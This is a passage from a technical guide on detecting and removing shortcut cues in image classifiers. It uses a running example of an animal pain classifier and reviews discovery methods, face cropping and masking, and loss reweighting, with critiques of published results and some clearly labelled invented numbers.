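A developer can test for shortcuts based on lighting, camera or skin colour because these are obvious possibilities. A shortcut may also be something that nobody thought to record, such as a blanket that one nurse puts in the recovery cage. Several methods search for such cues and produce a list of candidates, but all of them still require some human judgement.

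| Method | Input | Output | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering attention maps | A map for every image of one class | Groups of images with similar maps | Whether the marked region shows the target feature |
| Clustering errors | Images, labels and the classifier's answers | Groups of similar images with many errors | What the images share, and whether it caused the errors |
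| Inspecting internal features | The network's weights and activations | Features that raise the score for a class, with example images | Whether a feature shows the condition or its surroundings |
| Comparing prediction depth | The classifier and a copy trained without shortcuts | The number of layers each one needs to reach an answer | What the cue is |
| Counting words in captions | Images ranked by the model's score | Words that are unusually common at the top of the ranking | Which words name something irrelevant |

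### Clustering attention maps

Looking through thousands of maps by eye is slow, and it's easy to miss a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, which sorts the maps automatically:

1. Make a relevance map of every image for the class in question.
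2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from step 3 to decide which groups are distinct enough to show to a person.

Spectral clustering links similar maps and calculates eigenvalues from the links. Each group with no links to the others adds an eigenvalue of zero, so well-separated groups produce several values near zero and then a jump. For example, eigenvalues of 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.40 would suggest four groups.

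The researchers applied the method to an older kind of classifier than a neural network, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Its maps of horse pictures fell into four groups: one marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding scenery, and two marked a photographer's tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag. Cutting it out greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

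Lapuschkin and colleagues had already noticed the tag in individual maps, so the clustering only recovered a shortcut they knew about. They used it to find a new one in a neural network trained on the same photographs. That network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected the maps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

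Both cues were already in the photographs, so these results show that the method can find shortcuts but not how often it does. The method groups maps by where the marks fall, which is probably why one tag produced two groups. On pain images with aligned faces, a classifier that judged some animals by their eyelids and others by wet fur around the eyes might produce only one group, because the marks would fall in nearly the same place. Any faults in the maps also carry over into the groups.

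### Clustering the errors

A classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to make similar mistakes on images that break the pattern. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a collapsed lung. Many X-rays in public collections show patients who already have a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on patients who have not been treated. If a developer grouped the cases it missed, many would show no drain.

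*Domino* (2022) does this grouping automatically. It represents each image as an embedding, a list of numbers from a model trained on pictures and text together, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. It then groups images that have similar content and on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. Because phrases have embeddings too, it can describe each group with the phrases whose embeddings are closest to the group's. *Domino* needs the classifier's answers but not its weights.

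The description of a group of errors may be wrong, or it may name a feature that didn't cause them. If a group of images in which the classifier missed pain is labelled "a cat on a towel", the developer has to check how many correctly classified cats also have towels. Errors can also cluster for reasons other than a shortcut, and each cause needs a different remedy. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) tests its method on chest X-rays with three kinds of fault planted in the training data: a shortcut, a group with too few examples, and wrong labels.

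The public version of Domino's benchmark has 886 test cases, 520 of which use faces with a planted link between one attribute, such as wearing lipstick, and another. Planting a link does not guarantee that the classifier will fail. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) found that the classifiers did better than their overall accuracy on some of the groups that were supposed to cause errors. It therefore used only the worst group in each test case. Even a perfect method would have found no unusual errors in some of the other groups.

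The benchmarks are also easier than most real searches. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that they mainly use simplified shortcuts, such as those in Waterbirds. Domino's developers list finding groups with only a weak fault as an open problem, and a faint lighting cue in pain images could easily produce such a group.

*UNBOX* (2026) searches for words that describe what a classifier responds to, using only its output probabilities. A description of the whole class can miss a cue that matters in only some images, so the method also describes individual images and counts which descriptions recur. When the researchers used these descriptions to sort the Waterbirds images into groups and retrain a classifier, its worst-group accuracy was 88.6%. This is indirect evidence that the descriptions had identified the background.

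### Inspecting the features inside the network

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes by looking inside a network. The last layer of a classifier multiplies each internal feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score for a class. For the training images of one class, the researchers found the main ways in which these weighted features varied, using a standard technique called principal component analysis. The score then splits into one contribution from each component and a constant:

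score for the class = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant

The constant includes the average over the training images of that class. For each of the 128 components that varied most, the researchers started from a plain grey picture and changed it to maximize that component's contribution. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

For each component, a person then looked at the generated picture, the five training images with the largest contribution from that component, and Grad-CAM maps of all six images. They marked the component as a shortcut if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training images consistently showed that same feature, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322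 shortcuts remained in 233 classes.

One shortcut was a bird feeder, visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images. Others were graffiti for freight cars and eucalyptus plants for koalas. To confirm that a cue was a shortcut, the researchers found real photographs that showed the cue without the object. Four networks classified pictures of bird feeders as hummingbirds, including some with bees on the feeder.

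These photographs show that the cue alone can trigger the wrong answer, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected pictures that the networks had already misclassified. The researchers also did not plant any shortcuts, so nobody knows how many the search missed. An earlier search of ImageNet with looser criteria reported 630 shortcuts but missed the bird feeder.

The method would need changes before anyone used it on pain images. It requires a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, because pictures generated from an ordinary network look like noise. The rule about the maps would also reject a component for wet fur or skin colour, since the map would mark the animal or person.

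In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use both the network's internal features and its errors to find shortcuts. They break the network's activations on small image patches into ten recurring patterns per class, called concepts. For each misclassified image, they use the gradient to find how the activations would have to change to correct the answer. For example, if the network relies on a blue cage to detect pain, correcting a missed pain image may require more of the "blue cage" concept, and correcting a false alarm may require less.

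bias score = ½ × (share of misses where the correction switches the concept on + share of false alarms where it switches the concept off)

Changes in the opposite direction are subtracted from each share. In an invented example, the correction switches "blue cage" on in 14 of 20 misses and off in 5 of 10 false alarms. The score is ½ × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.6, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.55, so a person would look at the patches that most strongly activate the concept and decide what they show.

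The method reliably recovered the planted background on Waterbirds. Among concepts with a statistically significant link to the background, the average absolute phi was 0.39 for those above the cut-off and 0.15 for the rest. The method did much worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which gender is a shortcut for blond hair. The corresponding averages were 0.16 and 0.12. Vitry and colleagues suggest that patches of a single size do not capture a high-level attribute such as gender well. A developer looking for a shortcut based on a cat's breed could have the same problem.

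### Sparse autoencoders

A single internal feature often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. These features can be easier to interpret, because the images that activate a feature most may all show the same thing.

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used these features to suppress shortcuts in CLIP. The researchers divided the training images by whether they contained a known cue, then set to zero the features that were more active on average when it was present. This requires knowing the cue in advance. To find an unknown cue, a developer could list the features that raise the pain score most and look at the images that activate them. But being able to switch off a known cue doesn't show that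 someone would recognise an unknown one among thousands of features.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to automate that judgement. It searches a vision transformer for concepts that the model connects to a class but that rarely appear with that class in pictures pooled from three collections. Its examples are freight cars and hummingbirds, for which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found shortcuts. The pooled pictures need to be less biased than the training set, and a laboratory with one recovery room may have no such pictures.

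### Measuring how soon the network reaches its answer

A network may need fewer layers to classify an image when it uses an easy cue. The smallest number of layers it needs is called the prediction depth. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) monitored networks during training to detect harmful shortcuts. In *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024) applied prediction depth to medical images, but compared trained networks instead of monitoring one during training.

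*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes the experiment. The researchers trained one classifier on images without a planted shortcut and another on images in which a small red square or a faint curved line always appeared with one of the two labels. The image collections included CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. They then tested both classifiers on the same images, with the mark equally common under each label, and checked whether their average prediction depths differed. In an invented example, the clean classifier might need 7.5 of its ten layers on average and the other only 4.

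The researchers also used KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to find the layers in which the shortcut appeared. They report that this worked for several shortcuts, network types and datasets, and that a shortcut's visual complexity was linked to how deep in the network it appeared and how heavily the network relied on it. In their 2025 paper, Boland and colleagues add that shortcuts spread across the image affect the layers differently from those in one place.

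The 2024 experiment used only planted marks that predicted the label perfectly. According to the survey, natural shortcuts, such as differences between hospitals, remain untested. The method also needs training images without the shortcut, which are hard to collect if nobody knows what the shortcut is. Even when it works, it gives a warning and a location in the network but doesn't identify the cue.

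### Using language models to propose cues

In *SPELUNKA* (October 2026), Parent, Agarwal and colleagues describe a simpler way to name possible shortcuts. One program captions every image, another extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and a third merges words with the same meaning. The method then compares each word's frequency among the images a model ranks highest for a query with its frequency among all the images. It reports a word if resampling the images shows that the difference is unlikely to be chance. For example, when the researchers searched a collection of faces for "good", smiling faces were more common in one model's top results than in the whole collection.

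They tested the method on image search, not on classifiers, and it found both planted and naturally occurring cues. Fourteen of the 15 associations they could check on a second collection of faces had the same direction there.

To adapt it for a pain classifier, the developer could rank the images by pain score. The comparison should stay within one label, because if most animals in pain have a blanket, blankets will be common among high-scoring images even when the classifier ignores them. To use invented numbers, if captions mention a blanket in 20% of all no-pain images but in 60% of those with the highest pain scores, the blanket is worth testing.

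The captions don't have to be perfect. If the captioning program mentions a blanket in a share a of the images that have one and a share b of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (a − b) × true difference

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, an observed difference of 40 points implies a true difference of about 57. As long as a is larger than b, the observed difference is in the right direction. Both conclusions assume that the program makes errors at the same rate in both sets of images, which may not hold if it confuses the same things as the classifier. The method also can't find a cue that captions never mention, such as JPEG compression.

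*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) is one of the few studies with a clear count of how many learned shortcuts a method found. The researchers trained five sound classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter, and four of the classifiers learned the shortcut. To find these shortcuts, the researchers kept only the parts of each recording that mattered most to the prediction, had six models describe them, and kept the concepts that at least three models agreed on. This clearly identified three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so a person would have had to listen to the recordings to identify it.

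*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses a language model to propose a cue, generate or edit images to test it, and revise the proposal if the scores don't fit. The researchers built 130 models with planted cues, and the agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than descriptions from simpler methods did. They also built ten models with two cues each. The agent found both cues in four of the five models that needed both, but in only one of the five for which either cue was enough. An earlier agent that did not check its own conclusions never found both.

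The researchers think the agent stopped searching once it found one cue. A pain classifier that responds to either stitches or dim light could cause the same problem, so the developer should search again with the first cue removed. The planted cues were also unusually clean, because each model was an object detector whose score a second program lowered when the cue was missing. None of the models had learned a shortcut from skewed data. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer language models may do better.

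### Cues that appear in every image of a class

Most of these methods can find a shortcut only if it varies within a class, as the photographer's tag and the bird feeder did by appearing in only some of the pictures of their class. If a laboratory photographs every animal in pain in a dim room and every other animal in a bright one, the dim light doesn't separate one group of pain images from another, so clustering the maps can't isolate it. In the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, a cue that is identical in every image of the class goes into the constant and produces no component. Comparing word counts within one label wouldn't reveal it either.

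Clustering the errors fails too, because the lighting gives the right answer on every new image from the same laboratory, leaving no errors to cluster. Even if a shortcut has a few exceptions, they may not produce enough errors to reveal it. In the first invented laboratory, 25 of the 500 animals in pain were in white cages. A test set containing a fifth of the images would include about five of them, and five errors are hard to distinguish from chance.

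To solve this, the developer needs either images from elsewhere in which the cue and the label aren't linked, or a record of the cue. Searching the same images more thoroughly isn't enough.

A cue found with these methods is a hypothesis until a test on altered images confirms it. If removing and adding the blanket changes no more of the classifier's answers than the control edits do, the blanket may have been in the same pictures as the real shortcut, and the search has to continue.

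## Cropping and masking the image

When a test confirms that a classifier uses something in the background, the most direct remedy is to remove the background. A program finds the face and passes only that part of the image to the classifier. The altered-image tests hide regions only from a finished classifier, but this program runs during both training and use, so its mistakes affect both what the classifier learns and how it judges new images.

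### Four ways to cut out a face

The table runs from the method that removes least to the one that removes most.

| Method | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Box crop | Most of the cage, the room and the body | Background in the corners, and objects touching the face |
| Face alignment | Also the face's position, its size and its sideways tilt | The same background, and whether the head turns or nods |
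| Contour mask | Everything outside the outline | The outline itself, and objects in front of the face |
| Single-region crop | The rest of the face | Anything else inside the region, such as wet fur around the eye |

For a box crop, a face-finding program returns the corners of a rectangle. Faces are rounder than rectangles, so the crop always includes some background. An oval that touches all four sides fills π/4 of the box, or about 79%, leaving 21% as background. Adding a margin of a tenth of the face's width and height on each side raises the background's share to about 45%. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, cite a review of chest X-ray studies which found that networks given a box around the lungs still focused heavily on areas outside them.

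Face alignment moves every face into the same position. A program finds the eyes, then turns and resizes the image until they sit at fixed points. For example, if one eye is 60 pixels to the right of the other and 20 pixels higher, the line between them slopes by arctan(20/60), or about 18 degrees, and is about 63 pixels long. To put the eyes level and 80 pixels apart, the program turns the image by 18 degrees and enlarges it 1.27 times.

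Alignment can leave traces of what it corrected. A face that was far from the camera looks blurrier after the program enlarges it, and rotating an already cropped image leaves blank triangles in the corners. Rotating a flat image also can't correct a head that faces sideways or down. Rebuilding the face from a 3D model, as Fiorentini and colleagues did, can turn it towards the camera, but the program then has to generate any skin that the photograph didn't show.

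For a contour mask, a segmentation network classifies each pixel as face or background. To test how completely this removes a background cue, Bassi and colleagues trained networks to recognise three facial attributes, such as smiling, in photographs with a circle, square or triangle in the background that matched the attribute. An ordinary network had an F1 score of 0.974 on test images with matching shapes, 0.641 without shapes and 0.398 with misleading shapes. A network that received only masked faces scored 0.794 on all three test sets. The mask had removed the cue completely, and the score was close to the 0.802 of an ordinary network trained on images without shapes.

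The shapes were in the background, so this is the easiest case for a mask. Lighting, camera traces and skin colour remain after all four methods, just as they do after a background swap. Cues to identity also remain, even in images of animals. *Automated face recognition of rhesus macaques* (Witham, 2018) reports high accuracy at telling individual monkeys apart by their faces. Converting the images to grey and evening out their brightness weakens some of these cues, but shadows, noise and facial features remain.

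### A pain classifier for Japanese macaques

In *Deep Learning for Face Detection and Pain Assessment in Japanese macaques*, Gris, Crespo and colleagues (2024) compared a box crop with a contour mask. They filmed 22 female macaques with cameras attached to the cage bars. Sixteen had abdominal surgery. The researchers labelled videos of these macaques from before the operation "no pain" and those from the following morning, before the next dose of painkillers, "pain". The other six had no surgery and supplied only "no pain" images.

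The researchers processed the same 68 videos in two ways. In the first, they used RetinaFace, a face detector, to crop each face to a box. After they removed near-duplicates, blurred images and faces in profile, 11,445 images remained. In the second, they used Mask R-CNN, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, to cut out faces along their contours. They converted these cutouts to greyscale, evened out the brightness and filtered them in a similar way, leaving 19,216 images. They then trained ResNet50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

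They first trained on 75% of the images and tested on the rest, so the same animals appeared in both sets. In later runs, they kept two animals out of training and tested on those.

| Images | Layers trained | Familiar animals | Two new animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box crop | Last only | 70% | 48% |
| Box crop | All | 94% | 54% |
| Contour, grey, even brightness | Last only | 72% | 55% |
| Contour, grey, even brightness | All | 97% | 44% |

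Finally, they trained 20 more networks on the contour images with a new procedure that made much smaller adjustments in a second stage. These networks scored between 57% and 64% on two new animals, averaging 60%. In the abstract, they compare the 64% with the 48% to 54% from the box crops, and say the low accuracy after box extraction was probably due to irrelevant features such as the background, illumination, skin colour or objects in the enclosure.

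### Did the background cause the low accuracy?

Gris and colleagues report no test of this explanation, such as swapping the background, changing the lighting or training a network on the cage alone. Their wording is suitably cautious, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the contour mask raised accuracy from about 50% to 64% by removing a shortcut.

Accuracy near 50% isn't by itself evidence of a shortcut. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, a network that had learned nothing would score about the same, and so would one that answered "no pain" to almost every image. The box-crop networks behaved much like the second kind, recognising only 21% and 24% of the pain images of the new animals. The researchers suggest this may be because "no pain" images were more common in training.

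The usual sign of a shortcut is high accuracy on familiar data and much lower accuracy on other data. In the table, the box-crop network with all its layers trained fell from 94% on familiar animals to 54% on new ones, and the contour network fell further, from 97% to 44%. The contour network's images had no background or colour, so the mask had left something inside the outline that predicted the labels for the familiar animals but not for the new ones.

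Several things could explain this. The six animals without surgery had only one label, so recognising one of them was enough to get the answer right. Frames from the same video could also appear in both the training and test sets, as in the horse study, although the researchers had removed the most similar frames. The network may also have learned real signs of pain that were specific to those animals.

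The published accuracy of 48% is probably wrong. For that run, the paper reports that the network recognised 95% of the 544 "no pain" images and 21% of the 544 "pain" images, so the accuracy should be (95 + 21)/2 = 58%. The published precision figures also fit 58%. With this correction, the box crop did better than the contour mask on new animals in both comparisons, by 58% to 55% when only the last layer was trained and by 54% to 44% when all layers were trained.

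Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask, because the contour images were also grey and evenly bright and came from a different selection of frames. The test sets also differed, with 1,088 box crops and 1,943 contour images. Going by the published recognition rates, about 58% of the contour test images showed no pain, so a program that always answered "no pain" would have beaten both contour networks. The published counts for these two runs also add up to more images than the whole contour set contained.

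The researchers had already introduced the mask before the average rose to 60%. Between the earlier contour runs and the last 20, they changed the training procedure and used a test set with equal numbers of each label. The improvement is therefore better evidence for the new training than for the mask, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the last runs trained all the layers or only the final one.

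The 64% came from the best of the 20 runs, chosen by its score on the test animals, so it is probably too high. The 60% average is a better estimate of what one run would achieve.

### How little two animals can show

The last test set had 1,586 images, half of them showing pain, and all came from two macaques, about 793 images from each. If the images were independent, the 95% interval around 64% would run from about 62% to 66%. If results for the same animal have a correlation of only 0.01, the earlier correction for repeated images divides the number of images by 1 + 792 × 0.01 = 8.9. The test then provides about as much information as 178 independent images, and the interval widens to between 57% and 71%. With the correlation of 0.3 used in the earlier invented example, the test would provide less information than seven independent images.

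A pain classifier's accuracy can vary between individual animals. For *PainSeeker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) filmed six rats before and after fitting them with an orthodontic spring. Trained annotators labelled 1,138 face images using a grimace scale. The researchers cropped the faces by hand, then tested their network on each rat after training it on the other five. Accuracy was 73.4% overall, but ranged from 62.6% to 83.5% for individual rats. Testing on only the two hardest rats would have given about 65%, and on only the two easiest about 83%. With only two test animals, the choice of animals could therefore affect accuracy more than the choice of crop.

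*Automatic Recognition of Macaque Facial Expressions for Detection of Affective States* (Morozov, Parr and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that recognised six facial movements across individuals and even in a second species, so the poor results on new macaques also don't show that a network can't read macaque faces. The program's task was easier in one respect, because it named movements that people can see and didn't have to infer pain from them.

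### Trials that masked lungs and skin lesions

Medical researchers have better evidence about masks, because some trained the same kind of network with and without a mask and tested both versions on images from other hospitals. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, trained 50-layer networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles in images with or without the skin around the lesion. They used two public collections, HAM and ISIC, and repeated each training run five times. Bassi and colleagues trained 121-layer networks on chest X-rays, either whole or showing only the lungs.

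In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the labels, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and measure | Same source, unmasked | Same source, masked | External, unmasked | External, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, trained on HAM (balanced accuracy) | 89.4% | 87.6% | 57.6% | 69.9% |
| Melanoma, trained on ISIC (balanced accuracy) | 80.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
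| Covid-19 (macro F1) | Not given | Not given | 0.546 | 0.645 |
| Tuberculosis (macro F1) | Above 0.985 | 0.955 | 0.566 | 0.576 |

Wherever both figures are available, masking lowered the score on images from the same source. It raised the score on external images in all four rows, but two of the gains were too small to be strong evidence of improvement. One of these was the tuberculosis network's gain of 0.01, where each score had a margin of error of 0.05. Even with a mask, that network's score fell from 0.955 on images from the same source to 0.576 on external images, so most of the drop remained.

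The large gain for the HAM networks came mainly from one Portuguese hospital, where masking raised balanced accuracy from 63.2% to 84.4%. Most images from that hospital have black corners, which the networks seem to have associated with melanoma. When Maron and colleagues cropped off the corners but kept the rest of the skin, the unmasked networks scored 79.6%, so cropping alone gave about 16 of the 21 points. On images from two German hospitals, masking lowered the HAM networks' score from 75.7% to 71.1% and the ISIC networks' score from 74.6% to 68.7%. The researchers suspect poor segmentation on those images, but had no hand-drawn masks to check this.

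A mask can also leave traces of where an image came from. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) tested this by training networks to name the collection that each X-ray belonged to. Removing everything outside the lungs made the source harder to recognise, but not unrecognisable. The best F1 score, averaged over the two largest collections, fell from 0.93 for whole X-rays to 0.78 for lungs alone. Most of the Covid-19 images came from one of those collections and most of the healthy ones from the other, so the networks may partly have recognised the collection by the disease.

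In the same study, masking lowered the best F1 score for Covid-19 from 0.94 to 0.83. The researchers argue that the lower score is more realistic, because heat maps of the unmasked networks often marked text printed on the X-rays, such as a label for portable machines. They also tested masked networks on Covid-19 images from other collections and got an average F1 score of 0.74. They did not run that test on whole X-rays, so the result doesn't show whether masking helped.

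Tests on images from the same source as the training images can support opposite conclusions about masks. *AI-based localization and classification of skin disease with erythema* reports that networks without segmentation did best on two of three sets of magnified skin images, and concludes that they had learned to generalise best. In *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?*, Swaraj, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) conclude that lung segmentation is necessary for detecting Covid-19, relying on heat maps that a medical expert helped to interpret. Neither kind of evidence settles the question, because a mask that removes a useful shortcut should lower the score on images from the training source, as it did for Maron and colleagues, and heat maps have the weaknesses described earlier.

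### How a mask can introduce a shortcut

Like a blacked-out silhouette, the outline of a cut-out face can give the label away, because it shows how far the head is turned and whether it is lowered. Liu, Li and colleagues noticed that rats moved erratically and often changed head pose, partly because of discomfort. If animals in pain turn away from the camera more often, a contour mask preserves that cue and marks it with a sharp edge. Head pose may be a real sign of pain, or it may depend on where the food is after surgery.

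A developer can test whether the mask's outline predicts the label by training a network on the masks alone, with the face in white and everything else in black. If the network does better than guessing on new animals, the outline is predictive. Using a fixed oval of the same size and position on every aligned face removes this cue, but it leaves some background in or cuts off the ears.

The mask can also differ between labels because the segmentation network makes different mistakes on them. A common measure of its accuracy is the Jaccard index:

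Jaccard index = area in both masks / area in either mask

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hand-drawn mask covers 10,000 pixels, the network's mask covers 9,000, and they share 8,500. The index is 8,500/(10,000 + 9,000 − 8,500), or about 0.81. The developer should calculate it separately for pain and no-pain images. If the average is 0.92 for one label and 0.81 for the other, ragged edges or missing ears could reveal the label. Dim light could cause such a difference. *A comprehensive study of skin lesion segmentation and classification* describes an older segmentation method, based on brightness thresholds, as sensitive to colour and illumination.

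Small differences between masks can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. When Maron and colleagues replaced the segmentation network's masks with a dermatologist's on the Portuguese images, the ISIC networks' balanced accuracy fell from 86.4% to 76.1%, even though the dermatologist's masks should have been at least as accurate. The researchers suggest that the networks had adapted to features of the automatic masks, such as smooth edges or a rim of surrounding skin. Developers should therefore retest the whole classifier after updating the segmentation program.

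Filling the removed area with the image's own average colour can introduce another cue, because that colour can reveal how bright the room was. Black fill avoids this, but if the developer applies histogram equalisation after masking, the size of the black area affects the values of the remaining pixels. Histogram equalisation, a common way to even out brightness, replaces each pixel's value with the share of pixels in the image that are no brighter. Without a black border, a pixel of median brightness gets 0.5. If a black border takes up a fifth of the image, the median pixel in the rest of the image gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

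Swaraj and colleagues equalise the whole X-ray before cutting out the lungs, so a border outside the lungs can still change the brightness inside them. Developers can prevent this by applying the mask first and calculating the equalisation only from the pixels inside it. Objects in front of the target remain whichever step comes first. The same study shows X-rays with pacemakers and heart-monitor wires, and a wire that crosses a lung remains after segmentation.

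Cropping and masking also remove useful signs. A face crop hides a hunched back, which may matter if the developer counts posture as a legitimate cue. Maron and colleagues point out that extra blood vessels or sun damage in the skin around a lesion are associated with a higher risk of cancer, and a lesion mask removes both. If accuracy falls after masking, the classifier may have lost a shortcut, a real sign, or both.

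Finally, a network trained on masked images also needs masked images when it is used. When Bassi and colleagues removed the segmentation step from their Covid-19 system and gave its classifier whole X-rays, macro F1 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Labelling every X-ray in that test set as Covid-19 would have scored about the same. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what the system does when segmentation fails. Passing on the whole image is the worst choice, because the classifier will still return an answer. Rejecting the image and asking for another is safer, provided that segmentation does not fail much more often for animals in pain.

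### Single regions and rearranged faces

Cropping to the eyes or the mouth removes the most from the image, but it also removes signs of the condition that the classifier could have used. A fair comparison between crops has to keep the region at the same resolution, which the drowsiness study did not do.

Some networks learn which regions to use. *PainSeeker* divides its last grid of features into small regions, gives each one a score, and trains the network to put a clear gap between the five highest scores and the rest. The network reached 73.4% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary 18-layer network. It did better on four rats and worse on two, but six rats are too few to establish an advantage. Nothing in the training prevents the network from choosing a region for its lighting or wet fur.

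Gkikas, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *ReFace*, rearranged the face without removing any of it. They used videos of 65 volunteers who received mild, strong or no electrical stimulation. A program cropped each face to 224 × 224 pixels and cut it into four quadrants of 112 × 112. It then stacked the quadrants so that the network received the same position from all four together, such as the top left corner of each.

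The network classified pain as none, low or high. On 12 people outside the training set, it scored 56.00% with the rearranged face and 49.67% with the ordinary face when both used every tenth frame. The ordinary face had worked best on the validation people with every twentieth frame, and with that setting the network scored 54.00% on the 12 people. It is fairer to compare the two versions at their best settings, where the gap is two percentage points.

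Even that gap is uncertain, because the order reversed in the validation group when both versions used every twentieth frame. Averaged over accuracy, precision and F1, the ordinary face then scored 42.06% and the rearranged face 37.74%. Gkikas and colleagues did not repeat the training runs, and they acknowledge that the validation and test groups were small.

The bottom left quadrant alone scored 55.67%, almost as much as all four together. This could mean that a quarter of the face contains most of the visible signs of pain, or that the network used something present in every quadrant, such as head movement or a change in lighting. *ReFace* did not test for shortcuts, and rearranging the pixels removes none of them, so a developer should not treat the method as a remedy for a background cue. The results are evidence about how to arrange a face for one type of network.

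### A comparison that isolates the mask

To find out what a mask does, the developer has to change the mask and keep everything else the same. The comparison needs five versions of the same photographs: the full image, a box crop, a contour mask with a plain fill, a contour mask with a random background, and the outline alone. The random backgrounds should come from one pool, with no link to the label. The developer then follows the same steps for every version:

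1. Use only photographs in which both the face finder and the segmentation network succeed, and count the failures for each label.
2. Assign each animal to training, validation or test once, and keep that assignment for all five versions.
3. Keep the face the same size in pixels, which means that the full image needs a larger input.
4. Apply any change to colour or brightness to every version, or to none, and test its effect in a separate comparison.
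5. Train the same network with the same settings from several random starting points.
6. Test each network on new animals from the same laboratory and on animals from another one, using the version of the images it was trained on.

These results are invented, and guessing would score 50%.

| Version | New animals, same laboratory | Another laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 86% | 60% |
| Box crop | 84% | 66% |
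| Contour, plain fill | 80% | 70% |
| Contour, random background | 78% | 75% |
| Outline alone | 66% | 51% |

Accuracy with the contour on a random background is eight points lower than with the full image at the first laboratory and 15 points higher at the second. We would expect this pattern from removing a background shortcut. If accuracy had fallen at both laboratories, it would be more likely that the mask had removed real signs of pain or damaged the images.

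The outline alone scores 66% at the first laboratory and 51% at the second, so it predicts the label only at the laboratory where the developer collected the training images. That could explain why the plain fill, which makes the outline easy to see, does five points worse than the random background at the second laboratory. The box crop gets less than half the full gain there, which suggests the background left in its corners still matters.

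The number of animals decides whether differences like these mean anything. If s is the standard deviation of the difference between two versions from one animal to the next, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of test animals needed is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

Across the six rats, the difference between *PainSeeker* and the ordinary network had a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With that much variation, a developer would need (2.8 × 6.5 / 5)², or about 13, animals at each laboratory to detect a difference of five points. The factor of 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% level of confidence. A few more animals would be sensible, because the 6.5 comes from only six rats and from a comparison of two networks, and the effect of a mask may vary more.

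## Retraining the classifier to rely less on the shortcut

A mask can't remove a shortcut that lies on the face or affects the whole picture, as dim light does, and it has to be applied to every new image. Developers can instead change the training so that the shortcut no longer helps the classifier lower its loss. The choice of method depends on whether they know which group each image belongs to, where the target feature is, how to edit the cue, or only the labels.

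### Methods that need group labels

The simplest method is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each image by a weight so that every group counts equally. With N images in four groups, an image in a group of n images gets

weight = N / (4n)

The invented laboratory with two cages has groups of 475, 25, 25 and 475 images. Each image in a large group gets a weight of 1,000/(4 × 475), or about 0.53, and each image in a small group gets 1,000/(4 × 25), or 10. An image in a small group therefore counts 19 times as much as one in a large group. In the weighted data, cage colour no longer predicts the label, so the classifier that uses the cage scores 50%, while the one that uses the eyelids still scores 88%.

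Reweighting adds no new information, and 50 images now have half of the total weight. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, drops from 1,000 images to 190.

The main risk is that the network memorises the rare images. It can use the cage to classify the 950 ordinary images and memorise the other 50, perhaps by recognising the few animals in them. Its loss is then close to zero in every group, so multiplying a group's loss by 10 changes little. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, warn that a network can easily overfit the few rare images and keep using its shortcut. Stopping training early and applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, both make memorising harder. Developers can also discard ordinary images until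 the groups are equal, but this laboratory would keep only 100 of its 1,000 images.

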